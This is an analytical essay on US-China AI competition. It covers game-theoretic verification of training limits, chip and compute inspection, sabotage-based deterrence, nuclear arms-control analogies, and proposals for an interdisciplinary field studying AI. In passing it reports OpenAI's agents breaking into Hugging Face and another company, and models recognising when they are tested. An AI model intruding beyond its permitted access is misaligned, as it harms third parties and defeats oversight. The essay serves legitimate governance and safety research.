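On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Less than a week later, BIS released its rule on renting chips to Chinese companies. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI,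 but The Straits Times reported no major breakthrough (*Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Press accounts describe a conversation between the leaders and not a separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the exchange of testing practices took place as officials had planned.

The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). The new understanding is broader but vaguer than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor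 compliance, and they still have to decide which actions are major and how much human involvement is enough (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

None of this slows development. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, but agreeing to limit the pace of AI would be much harder than agreeing on a telephone line.

### Why defensive steps alarm a rival

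When one state arms itself out of fear, its neighbour may see a threat and arm too, leaving both less safe. The political scientist John Herz called this the security dilemma in 1950. Robert Jervis added in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when outsiders can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

Frontier AI fits Jervis's second condition very well, because the same capability can serve both attack and defence. A model that finds flaws in American software so that engineers can repair them will also find flaws in Chinese software. It is less clear whether AI favours attackers or defenders. Attackers may benefit first, while defenders are still installing repairs, but over time defenders may be able to fix most of the flaws.

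Bessent's comments after Shenzhen illustrate the dilemma. He said that Chinese models were behind AI-based attacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. An official in Washington can sincerely regard this as self-protection, but an official in Beijing will notice that the country promising to stay ahead is also cutting off China's supply of chips.

Amodei's plan had the same difficulty. He wanted to slow down, but he also wanted tighter chip controls, better protection against theft and action against distillation, so that China would not overtake the democracies. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep American dominance. That reading is uncharitable, but under the plan China would have to accept permanent second place in return for safety.

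Embedded evaluators don't solve this problem. A METR employee at Anthropic can tell Americans whether the company is keeping its promises, but Chinese officials have no particular reason to believe her. They would want their own inspectors, or equipment whose readings they could check.

### A game with inspectors

A simple game shows why inspection matters. Two governments agree to hold back their largest training runs. Each can keep the deal or cheat by secretly training a stronger model. In the table, the first number is the payoff to the government choosing the row and the second is the payoff to its rival. The numbers are illustrative.

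| | Rival keeps the deal | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the deal** | 3, 3 | −8, 10 |
| **Cheat** | 10, −8 | 0, 0 |

If nobody can detect cheating, each government does better by cheating. It gets 10 instead of 3 if the other keeps the deal, and 0 instead of −8 if the other cheats. In this prisoner's dilemma, both cheat and get 0, although both would have preferred the 3 from a deal that held.

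Now suppose that inspectors catch a cheat with probability p, and that a government caught cheating ends up with −5 because of sanctions and lost trust. Against a rival that keeps the deal, cheating is worth on average

10 × (1 − p) − 5 × p = 10 − 15p

This is less than 3 when p is above 7/15, or about 47%, so with these numbers inspectors could miss half of all violations.

But inspection does not guarantee cooperation. A government that expects its rival to cheat prefers to cheat too, because the 0 it gets when both cheat is better than what it gets by holding back alone. Once the chance of detection passes 47%, the deal can hold if both sides expect it to, but it can still collapse if either side loses confidence. Diplomacy and small early agreements matter because they can build that confidence, even when they limit nothing important.

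The 47% threshold also depends heavily on how much a state gains from undetected cheating. If that gain is 50 instead of 10, inspectors must catch more than 85% of violations. Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI wins" implies that the gain is enormous, and a government that believes this will want almost perfect inspection before it signs an agreement.

Fear of an accident, by contrast, makes cheating easier to deter. Suppose a government believes that finishing a secret run carries a 5% chance of a disaster, which it counts as a loss of 100. Undetected cheating is then worth only 5, and a detection rate above 20% deters it, assuming that inspectors stop the run before any disaster. If the government puts the chance at 10%, undetected cheating is worth nothing, and it would keep the deal without inspectors.

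A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express, reaches a similar result with a more detailed model. It varies the capability gap between two players, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize to win. In some cases both players pause or both race. In others, both would like to pause but fear that the other won't, or the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. The laggard stops racing when it expects a catastrophe to do more harm, not when its supply of chips falls. If that is right, showing Chinese officials the evidence from the Hugging Face attack might do more to bring about an agreement than another chip export rule.

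Knowing how far along rivals are can make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that can go faster by skimping on safety. In the model, a team that sees it is slightly behind has a strong reason to take risks. Inspectors who confirm that a rival is keeping to a limit are therefore more useful than inspectors who publish everyone's exact progress.

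### Sabotage as a deterrent

States can also restrain each other without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, described a form of deterrence they called mutual assured AI malfunction. If a state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by spying and quietly corrupting the training, then attack the power supply or cooling, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. Because each state would expect this, none would make the attempt. The three argued that the great powers are already in roughly this position, since data centres are large and easy to damage.

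The threat of sabotage can restrain a state only if the threat is believable, rivals notice an attempt to pull ahead in time to stop it, and their sabotage succeeds. The state must also expect its rivals to leave it alone if it holds back, or it gains nothing by doing so. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted governments to make the situation more stable by explaining in advance how they would respond to particular actions, building data centres away from cities, and being open enough about their projects that nobody attacks by mistake.

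Critics disputed most of these conditions. Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, thought the comparison with nuclear deterrence was misleading. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas a state trying to stop a rival's AI project would have to strike first, perhaps at a nuclear-armed country, over research it only partly understands. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two AI policy researchers, doubted that a state could see a rival's progress clearly or do lasting damage. The non-profit MIRI thought that waiting for AI to begin improving itself would leave too little time, so states would have to set the threshold for action much earlier.

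Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied later in 2025, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, that a threat can deter without being certain to work and that states have lived with unclear red lines before. They argued that a government that expected a rival to gain lasting control over it would probably accept serious risks to prevent this. They also thought the critics had no better alternative, since an unrestrained race would be more dangerous.

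That reply is fairly convincing on whether states would be tempted to use sabotage, but less so on whether it would work. The Stuxnet program, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have written, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them within a year or so. A company with backup copies of its weights could recover faster by moving to another data centre. Repeated sabotage might still delay a project, but the victim would learn from each attack how to defend itself.

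Deterrence by sabotage would also make accidents more dangerous. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into an American company. If they had broken into a Chinese AI laboratory, Chinese officials could reasonably have mistaken it for the start of a sabotage campaign against their programme. The new incident channel would be valuable in such a case if OpenAI noticed the attack and Chinese officials believed the explanation.

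### What inspectors could count

Nuclear agreements mostly limit things that people can count. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors from the other side watched. New START, which expired in February 2026, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency tracks civilian nuclear material by weight. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb and aims to detect within about a month if that much goes missing in a form ready for weapons use.

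Governments often left what they couldn't check out of their treaties. The New Indian Express gives the example of the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but did not ban underground tests.

Amodei suggested a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s. The New Indian Express objects that a satellite can count missile launchers but can't measure a rate of self-improvement, and that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. The objection is sound for satellites, but an auditor inside a company could check how much computing power it gives to automated research, as economists have proposed. That would require far more access than SALT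 did.

The most promising things to monitor are advanced chips, electricity use and large training runs. Very few factories can make the chips, so inspectors could in principle record each chip as it leaves the factory. A training run of 10^26 operations would take 30,000 H100s a little over three months, and the chips and their cooling would draw roughly 45 megawatts. A site that size is hard to hide from satellites or the local electricity company, but satellite images and power records can't show what the chips are doing.

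In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check whether states are keeping an agreement to limit AI training. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were processing. The developer would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would check that some of the snapshots matched it. Inspectors would also track chips from the factory so that nobody could stockpile them in secret.

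They would not need to look at many chips. If a forbidden run uses 1% of a country's registered chips, each randomly chosen chip has a 1% chance of revealing it, so

chance of detection = 1 − 0.99^n

where n is the number of chips checked. Checking 63 chips gives about a 47% chance, just enough to make cheating unattractive in the game above, and 300 gives about 95%.

Repeating part of the calculation would also be fairly cheap. To re-run a thousandth of a training run of 10^26 operations, inspectors would need about 70,000 chip-hours, or 100 H100s running for a month. At a typical 2025 rental price of $2.50 an hour, this would cost about $175,000, compared with about $175 million for the full run. Salaries, secure equipment and chip tracking would add much more, and a government might want to check dozens of runs a year, but the total would still be small compared with what the companies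 spend.

Unregistered chips are a much more serious problem. If a government hides 30,000 chips from the count, inspectors can check every registered chip and find no violations. Smugglers may have brought over 100,000 chips into China in 2024 alone, so the initial count would have a large margin of error.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, including whistleblowers. Anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat several layers at once. But many of the devices did not exist yet, or no one had seriously tried to defeat them. They would also have to let a Chinese inspector confirm how a company was using its chips without learning the company's trade secrets,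 and the Chinese government would have to be sure that an American chip contained no hidden switch.

Human methods of verification could start sooner because governments already know how to interview staff, examine purchase records and visit buildings. Large AI projects also employ many people who might talk. These methods probably work better in the United States, where employees have published open letters about their own companies, than in China. An American negotiator could reasonably worry that a secret American project would leak within weeks while a Chinese one stayed hidden.

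Progress in algorithms makes all of this harder over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 30,000 chips today would need about 3,300 in two years. Those chips would draw around 5 megawatts, as much as many ordinary data centres use. MIRI's 2025 draft treaty deals with this by setting very low limits, which are harder to evade but need much more intrusive enforcement. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the 2025 rule on weights, and require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars, so inspectors would have to visit universities and ordinary businesses as well as the frontier laboratories.

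### How far the nuclear analogy holds

During the Cold War, governments owned the weapons they negotiated about, but private companies own nearly all frontier AI. A government that signed a treaty to slow down would have to impose it on companies with investors and trade secrets to protect. Other treaties also bind private companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, allows international inspectors into private chemical plants. But the chemical industry supported that treaty, whereas a slowdown would require AI companies to give up part of their main business.

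A bigger difference is that frontier AI is dual use. Limiting training would also delay better medicines and software, while cutting warheads takes nothing away from civilians. Civilian nuclear power is a closer comparison. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons gave up the right to build them and accepted inspections in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. A similar bargain for AI might offer chips and access to models to countries that accept monitoring.

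The analogy with nuclear weapons is weakest here because model weights are easy to copy. Enriching enough uranium for a bomb takes large factories and usually years of work, and a country that hands over its uranium no longer has it. The weights of Kimi K3 fit on a single commercial disk drive, and inspectors cannot confirm that every copy is gone. An agreement could do little about existing models, so it would have to limit the training of new ones.

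Large data centres are at least as conspicuous as missile silos, which makes the analogy with nuclear arms control stronger than people sometimes assume. But the research inside them is better hidden, and in that respect AI resembles biology. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. This is the strongest precedent for people who distrust an AI agreement without verification.

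The other difficulty is how fast AI is changing. The first SALT agreements took two and a half years to negotiate, and missiles changed fairly little in that time. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete keeps growing tenfold a year, it would grow about 300-fold over the same period. Negotiators would need to agree on a procedure for revising the limits, because any fixed limit would soon be out of date.

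Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser conclude from the early nuclear-weapons complex and two other cases that AI needs continuing democratic oversight, according to *Realizing the Promise and Minimizing the Perils of AI for Science* (Jamieson, Kearney and Mazza, 2025). Security specialists can easily neglect such oversight, since secret inspections may satisfy two governments while leaving both publics uninformed.

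### Losing the lead or losing control

Opponents of a slowdown have serious arguments. The United States may never recover if it keeps a deal that China breaks, and the countries that depend on American protection would suffer too. Bessent has said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. A slowdown would also delay cures, and some people who are ill now would die before those cures arrived.

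People who fear the race answer that losing control of an AI system would hurt everyone, including the winner. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but argues that the danger of a Chinese lead has been asserted more than demonstrated. He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to make those irrelevant, he sees no reason to assume the United States would still control it.

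The two sides disagree mostly about the size of the prize and the chance of disaster, the two values that determine the game's outcome. Neither has much evidence for its figures. But the measured gap between the countries limits what the United States could do alone. Most estimates put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones, and Amodei wants an extra year or two. An American slowdown that long would use up the whole lead unless China slowed down as well.

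Amodei would first widen the American lead with stricter controls on chips. This would give American developers more time, and as China fell further behind, its leaders might see more benefit in a limit on both sides. Or they might conclude that the Americans would never offer them fair terms, and focus on catching up. Xi's appeal in Shenzhen for coordination fits the first possibility, but he would have had good reason to make it anyway, because Washington had restricted China's access to chips just days earlier.

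## What a new interdisciplinary field would study

To predict what rival governments will do, security specialists need estimates of how much those governments could gain from advanced AI and how dangerous it could be. Economists and computer scientists can't yet provide these estimates. Some researchers conclude from gaps like this that advanced AI needs its own field, while others expect existing fields to adapt.

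### What each discipline takes as given

Economists who model self-improving AI use benchmark scores to measure its ability. Testers know how unreliable those scores can be, but they have to assume how skilled and patient an attacker is. Judges deciding whether a company took reasonable care rely on engineers to tell them which precautions work, while the engineers want to know how much care the law expects. These assumptions are reasonable within each field, since nobody can study everything at once. They cause problems when an official combines the results, because people in one field have treated another field's rough guess as a fixed number.

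In *Charles Ferguson worries that our policymaking infrastructure is incapable of comprehending*, Ferguson blames tunnel vision. Ferguson, a technology investor and documentary director, founded a web-software company thirty years ago and wrongly believed it would help truth-tellers get past gatekeepers. He sees the same naivety in young AI founders, one of whom told him people could deal with deepfakes simply by checking that a source was trustworthy. He thinks economists make the opposite mistake by expecting smooth, gradual gains and dismissing extreme outcomes. His evidence is mostly anecdotal, and he holds stakes in many AI companies. His picture of economics is also partly out of date, since economists such as Jones and Cunningham now model extinction and runaway growth.

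Disciplines can also disagree about what counts as success. The World Economic Forum's *Designing AI for humanity* (2025) observes that "efficient" is praise in engineering but can be a warning in the humanities. If AI takes over the repetitive parts of a creative job, an engineer sees time saved, while a teacher may see the loss of practice that builds expertise. The article also cites diesel cars, whose supporters failed to consider health effects already known from research on respiratory illness.

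Disciplines can disagree without noticing because they use the same word for different things. To an engineer, "risk" usually means the probability of a failure multiplied by the damage. A security analyst thinks of an opponent who will look for whatever weakness the engineer left, so past failure rates are a poor guide. In the EU AI Act, "high-risk" is a legal category that depends largely on what a system is for. To a tester, "capability" means success on a set of tasks, but a military planner would also count trained people and supplies. An economist may measure "values" by what people will pay, while an AI developer uses the word for the tendencies that training has given a model.

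Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026) argue in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* that words borrowed from psychology mislead officials and companies. If an employee behaves well for a year, her manager can take this as evidence of character and give her more responsibility, but an AI agent's clean record shows only that it worked under the conditions it encountered. A hospital that calls its agent "trustworthy" and gives it wider access may be drawing a conclusion that is reasonable only about a person. The paper offers six questions for checking a policy document, including whether the document treats higher benchmark scores as a sign of maturity and whether it names a person responsible for every output.

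The argument is conceptual rather than experimental. It opens with Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened users in 2023. Microsoft said long conversations "confused" the model, and limited their length. Lasser-Chere and her colleagues concede that the limits were defensible and that they can't show a different description would have led to different engineering. Some of their reading of the EU AI Act is also strained. They object that its ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques treats the system as having intentions, but the Act places its duties on companies and people. Their warning about track records is more useful, particularly now that models can recognise when someone is testing them.

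### The main proposals

The computer scientists Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, then at MIT, argued in Nautilus that the study of AI systems should no longer be left to the people who build them. Their article, *Machine Behavior Needs to Be an Academic Discipline*, compares the situation to letting neuroscientists alone design schools and fight tax evasion. In 2019, they and 21 others set out the field in more detail in *Machine behaviour*, proposing to study machines as biologists study animals, by watching what they do in different surroundings.

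The paper "Machine Behaviour" borrows four questions from the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen. They also fit the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. A researcher could ask what triggered the break-in (mechanism), what in the agents' training had taught them to get past obstacles (development), why companies keep building agents that behave this way (function), and what the agents inherited from earlier models (evolution). She could ask each question about one agent, about all 700 together, or about the agents and the staff who were supposed to watch them.

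Rahwan and colleagues wanted randomised experiments, field observation and population statistics to be central to the field, because few computer scientists have formal training in them. They warned that researchers who pose as ordinary users may break a website's terms of service and risk prosecution. Their funders included the US National Science Foundation, American military and intelligence research agencies, Germany's Max Planck Society and the Future of Life Institute.

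The approach has spread more widely than its name. Rahwan, in *Machine Behavior*, lists the programme's early papers and a platform called TuringBox, where outsiders could test algorithms. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), from researchers in Hong Kong and Beijing, proposes a similar science under a new name, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the study of behaviour as a complement to looking inside the models. But testing organisations such as METR and AISI, which rely heavily on computer scientists, now do much of the work Rahwan wanted from social scientists.

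A second group starts from governments and companies instead of machines. In 2018 Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a research agenda for AI governance. It covered what AI will be able to do, how states and companies will compete over it, and how it should be governed. Dafoe's programme later became the Centre for the Governance of AI, an independent non-profit. Much of its money has come from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), whose main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

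The Institute for Law & AI's literature review, *Advanced AI governance*, sorts research in the field into studies that clarify the problem, studies that identify who could address it, and concrete proposals. The methods include history, law, game theory and forecasting. The review found more organised work on describing the problem than on drafting solutions, and estimated that it covered at most 70% of the research, partly because much of that research is unpublished. People in the field helped bring compute thresholds and pre-release tests into public policy. The review defines the field as the "study and shaping" of governance. Combining the two is a strength, but researchers who campaign for a rule may be slow to notice that it has failed.

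*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) covers an even wider range of problems, from making AI more capable to coping with its effects on how people see themselves. Its list comes from AI2050, a five-year, $125 million programme funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, and is more a guide for grant-making than a plan for a discipline.

"Technical AI governance" is narrower. In 2024 Anka Reuel, Ben Bucknall and more than 30 colleagues from universities, non-profits and companies catalogued the technical problems that officials need solved. For example, an auditor may need to test a model without being able to steal it. Researchers use computer science and cryptography to answer questions that come from law and policy. The subject had its own workshop at a leading machine learning conference in 2025. Technical AI governance is probably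 the easiest of these proposals to judge, because an engineer can try to break a verification device and report the result.

Companies have begun to organise such research too. In March 2026 Anthropic set up the Anthropic Institute, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic forms institute to study long-term AI risks facing society* (2026). It began with about 30 people from three of the company's research teams (The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*). Anthropic also hired outsiders, including Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia.

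Anthropic (2026) published the Institute's agenda in May, and some of the questions in it cross disciplines. One is whether AI companies could slow adoption in one industry at a time, as a central bank slows an economy by raising interest rates. Another is whether the law on abandoned ships could help courts deal with AI agents that nobody is supervising. The Institute can study these questions with usage records and internal data that no university has. Anthropic also pledged an initial $200 million for outside economic research, though Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*, found few details of how it would spend the money.

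### The case for leaving it to existing fields

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton gave critics their best general argument in the 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products with them, and getting those products adopted. Adoption is slow because people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and jobs around it. Rules and caution slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals.

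Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that harm depends on context the model doesn't have. A request for a persuasive email may come from a marketing department or a fraudster, so an email filter is a better defence than relying on the model to infer the purpose. They conclude that governments should make society more resilient and be wary of restricting who has AI, because restrictions concentrate power in a few companies. Narayanan and Kapoor do not oppose research across disciplines, but if they are right, the people who regulate hospitals already have most of the expertise needed to deal with AI in hospitals.

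Established fields also adapt by growing subfields, as they have been doing for AI. METR fits a standard statistical curve to its test results, economists use elasticities, and proposals for inspecting chips rely on random sampling. People trained in those methods can spot a bad elasticity or a biased sample. A new department would have to hire staff, design courses and start journals. A student who began a doctorate there in 2027 might finish in 2032, after many new generations of models had appeared.

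Critics can find support in *On the importance of AI research beyond disciplines*, in which Dignum, Casey and colleagues (2023) favour interdisciplinary research but admit that it is hard to evaluate. Each project has to build its own method, and universities mostly promote people for work within a discipline. They propose judging research partly by its capacity to shape debate, and think that raising new questions matters more than testing initial hypotheses. These standards could reward work that is persuasive but wrong, and an official deciding whether to switch off a model needs tested hypotheses.

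The field could also become biased towards AI companies if it depends on them for data, grants and jobs, even if nobody lies. In medicine, a 2017 Cochrane review found that industry-sponsored drug and device studies reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. Anthropic promised that its Institute would report candidly, but later the same year the company redacted METR's report on Anthropic's research. Philanthropy doesn't wholly solve the problem, because philanthropists can also invest in AI companies, as Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt both did with Anthropic in 2021.

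### Replies to the critics

Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that AI is already spreading unusually fast and could speed up its own development before most businesses have adapted. The events of 2026 support part of this. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though Hugging Face had not adopted them, so slow procurement would not have protected it. But Narayanan and Kapoor still have the better evidence on the wider economy, because surveys of companies find little effect on productivity. They and the AI Futures forecasters later published a list of points they agreed on, including that governments need more capacity to follow the industry.

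Supporters of a new field can argue that existing subfields do good work but that nobody is responsible for the links between them. Under the 2025 rule on model weights, for example, engineers could count training operations and lawyers could draft a licence requirement, but neither group alone could check whether the count would remain a reasonable indicator of danger. According to Information Age's *It’s time to study machine behaviour across disciplines, finds MIT paper*, Rahwan made a similar complaint in 2019, saying that economists and political scientists were already studying AI but "largely in silos".

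The objection about independence applies to existing disciplines too. Ferguson recalls that in 2004, four years before the financial crisis, the dean of Columbia's business school and the chief economist of Goldman Sachs wrote that derivatives made the financial system safer. A new field could at least set rules on disclosure and publication from the start. Standards are harder to invent, but researchers can borrow them, for instance by publishing their predictions before they see the data. People from several fields would need to keep working on the same question beyond a single conference, but they would not need a new department.

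### How comparable fields formed

Nuclear strategy developed as a field with military sponsorship. In 1946 the US Army Air Forces set up Project RAND at an aircraft company. The project became an independent non-profit in 1948, and economists, mathematicians, physicists and political scientists worked together there. In the early 1950s a RAND team led by the mathematician Albert Wohlstetter showed that a surprise attack could destroy American bombers at their overseas bases, and the Air Force changed its plans. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling published *The Strategy of Conflict*, which helped lay the foundations of arms control.

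The field gained influence quickly, but much of its work was secret and funded by the Air Force. Lynn Eden, a Stanford researcher, later showed that American planners had calculated blast damage for decades and left out fire, which would often have destroyed a larger area. They measured damage by blast because it was easier to predict. The concern that smoke from burning cities would cool the climate came in the early 1980s, mainly from atmospheric scientists outside the field.

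Cybersecurity began with a similar sponsor and opened up later. A task force led by RAND's Willis Ware reported to the Pentagon on computer security in 1970. In 1983 the Pentagon published criteria for certifying secure computers, but evaluations took so long that products were often out of date by the time they passed. After a student's worm disabled thousands of computers in November 1988, the government paid Carnegie Mellon University to set up a centre to coordinate responses. From 1999 a public list gave each known software flaw a common name, so that researchers and companies could tell when they were discussing the same flaw.

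Economists came late to computer security. In 2001 Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, argued that many security failures came from bad incentives. American banks generally had to refund customers who disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, while British banks could more easily blame the customer. The British banks became careless and suffered more fraud, even though they spent more on security. A workshop on the economics of security followed in 2002, more than thirty years after Ware's report. The field gained shared names and scores for flaws, but many companies came to equate security with a checklist or a severity score.

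Environmental economics stayed closest to its parent discipline. The Ford Foundation paid for Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute, in 1952. The field had its own journal by 1974 and a professional association by 1979. In 1990 Congress adopted one of its main ideas, a market in permits to emit sulphur dioxide, and power stations cut their emissions for less than many people had expected. Some ecologists and economists thought the field reduced nature to prices and started a rival society for ecological economics in the late 1980s.

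Its methods were also challenged in court. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, economists working for Alaska asked Americans what they would pay to prevent another such spill, and put the loss at $2.8 billion. Economists paid by Exxon attacked the method. The government then asked a panel led by two Nobel laureates to judge it, and in 1993 the panel set out conditions under which a court could use such surveys. AI research has no comparable panel. One might have helped Anthropic and the Commerce Department settle their dispute over Fable 5.

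Each field took about 14 to 40 years to go from its first institution to its main achievements, and AI policy doesn't have that long. The quickest things to copy are the panel, the shared names for flaws and the practice of putting different specialists in the same building.

### A research programme

The most urgent question is probably which measured capability should trigger which legal duty. Researchers could ask people with modest computing skills to break into a copy of a small hospital's network, and decide at random who may use the model. If 5% succeed without it and 20% with it, the model adds 15 percentage points. Criminologists would estimate how many such people would try, and economists would put a cost on the harm. A duty is worthwhile if

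probability that the model is dangerous × harm the duty would prevent > cost of the duty

Suppose, for illustration, that a model might cause $300 million in harm, and that either a duty to keep detailed logs, costing $1 million, or a duty to withdraw the model, costing $200 million, would prevent it. Logging is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above about 0.3%, but withdrawal only if it is above about 67%. The same test result could therefore justify requiring logs but not a shutdown. A convincing answer would be a scale of duties, published in advance, that identifies the dangerous models in the next generation better than training compute does.

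Any such scale will change how companies behave. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that regulators treat risk as a fixed property of a system, while companies redesign and relabel their products to stay out of the strict category. He recommends simulating a rule before adopting it, though the results depend on the simulation's assumptions about companies. Once a rule is in force, economists can check whether models cluster just below its threshold, as they do with taxpayers who report incomes just below a tax bracket. If the general trend implies ten models just under a compute threshold and there are 25, companies probably held back or reclassified about 15. Engineers would then test whether those models are any safer than the ones just above the line, to learn whether the threshold reduces risk or only changes the paperwork.

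Researchers could estimate how much delay an export control causes, and what it costs, by comparing developers that the November chip rule affects with foreign developers that it doesn't. If Chinese models fall from seven months behind the frontier to ten, and French and Korean models from 12 to 13, the rule may account for about two of the three extra months. If the rule cost companies and customers $6 billion, each month of delay would have cost $3 billion. The data would include test scores, chip rental prices and licence records. Security specialists would also have to find out how defenders used the extra time. The margin of error will be wide because there are so few developers, and better defences against distillation, which began at about the same time, could explain some of the delay. An estimate that ruled out either no delay or a delay of more than six months would still be useful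 to officials, who have never said how much delay they want.

Another question is whether governments can act before people lose control of self-improving AI. Economists would need audited spending data and experiments inside AI companies. Lawyers and political scientists would measure how long officials take to notice a warning, agree on a response and carry it out. Anthropic's agenda suggests a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, which could measure some of these times if governments took part. The field would then look for a warning sign that appears early enough for officials to act. If they need nine months and the sign gives them six, they must find an earlier sign or obtain their powers in advance.

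Courts and insurers need to know which precautions work for AI agents. To test an alarm, companies could plant harmless fake break-ins among their test runs and measure how soon staff notice with and without it. They would also have to report how many hours their agents work, so that others could calculate the rate of real break-ins. Two break-ins in a million hours would be far more worrying than two in a billion, and the public does not know which is closer to the actual rate. If a monitoring system reliably cut detection time from weeks to an hour at a known price, courts and insurers would have a standard to apply.

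Finally, researchers could study what evidence would persuade a government that distrusts the one providing it. In a 2009 nuclear disarmament exercise, Norwegians played a nuclear state dismantling a warhead and British specialists played the inspectors, so that both sides could learn what inspectors can confirm without seeing secrets. American and Chinese researchers could run a similar exercise in a data centre, with one team hiding a training run and the other looking for it. Engineers would record how often the inspectors caught the run and how often they raised a false alarm, while political scientists would ask officials from both countries which findings they would believe. The exercise would succeed if both sides accepted the procedure beforehand, the inspectors caught enough hidden runs to deter cheating, and neither side learned how to build the other's model.
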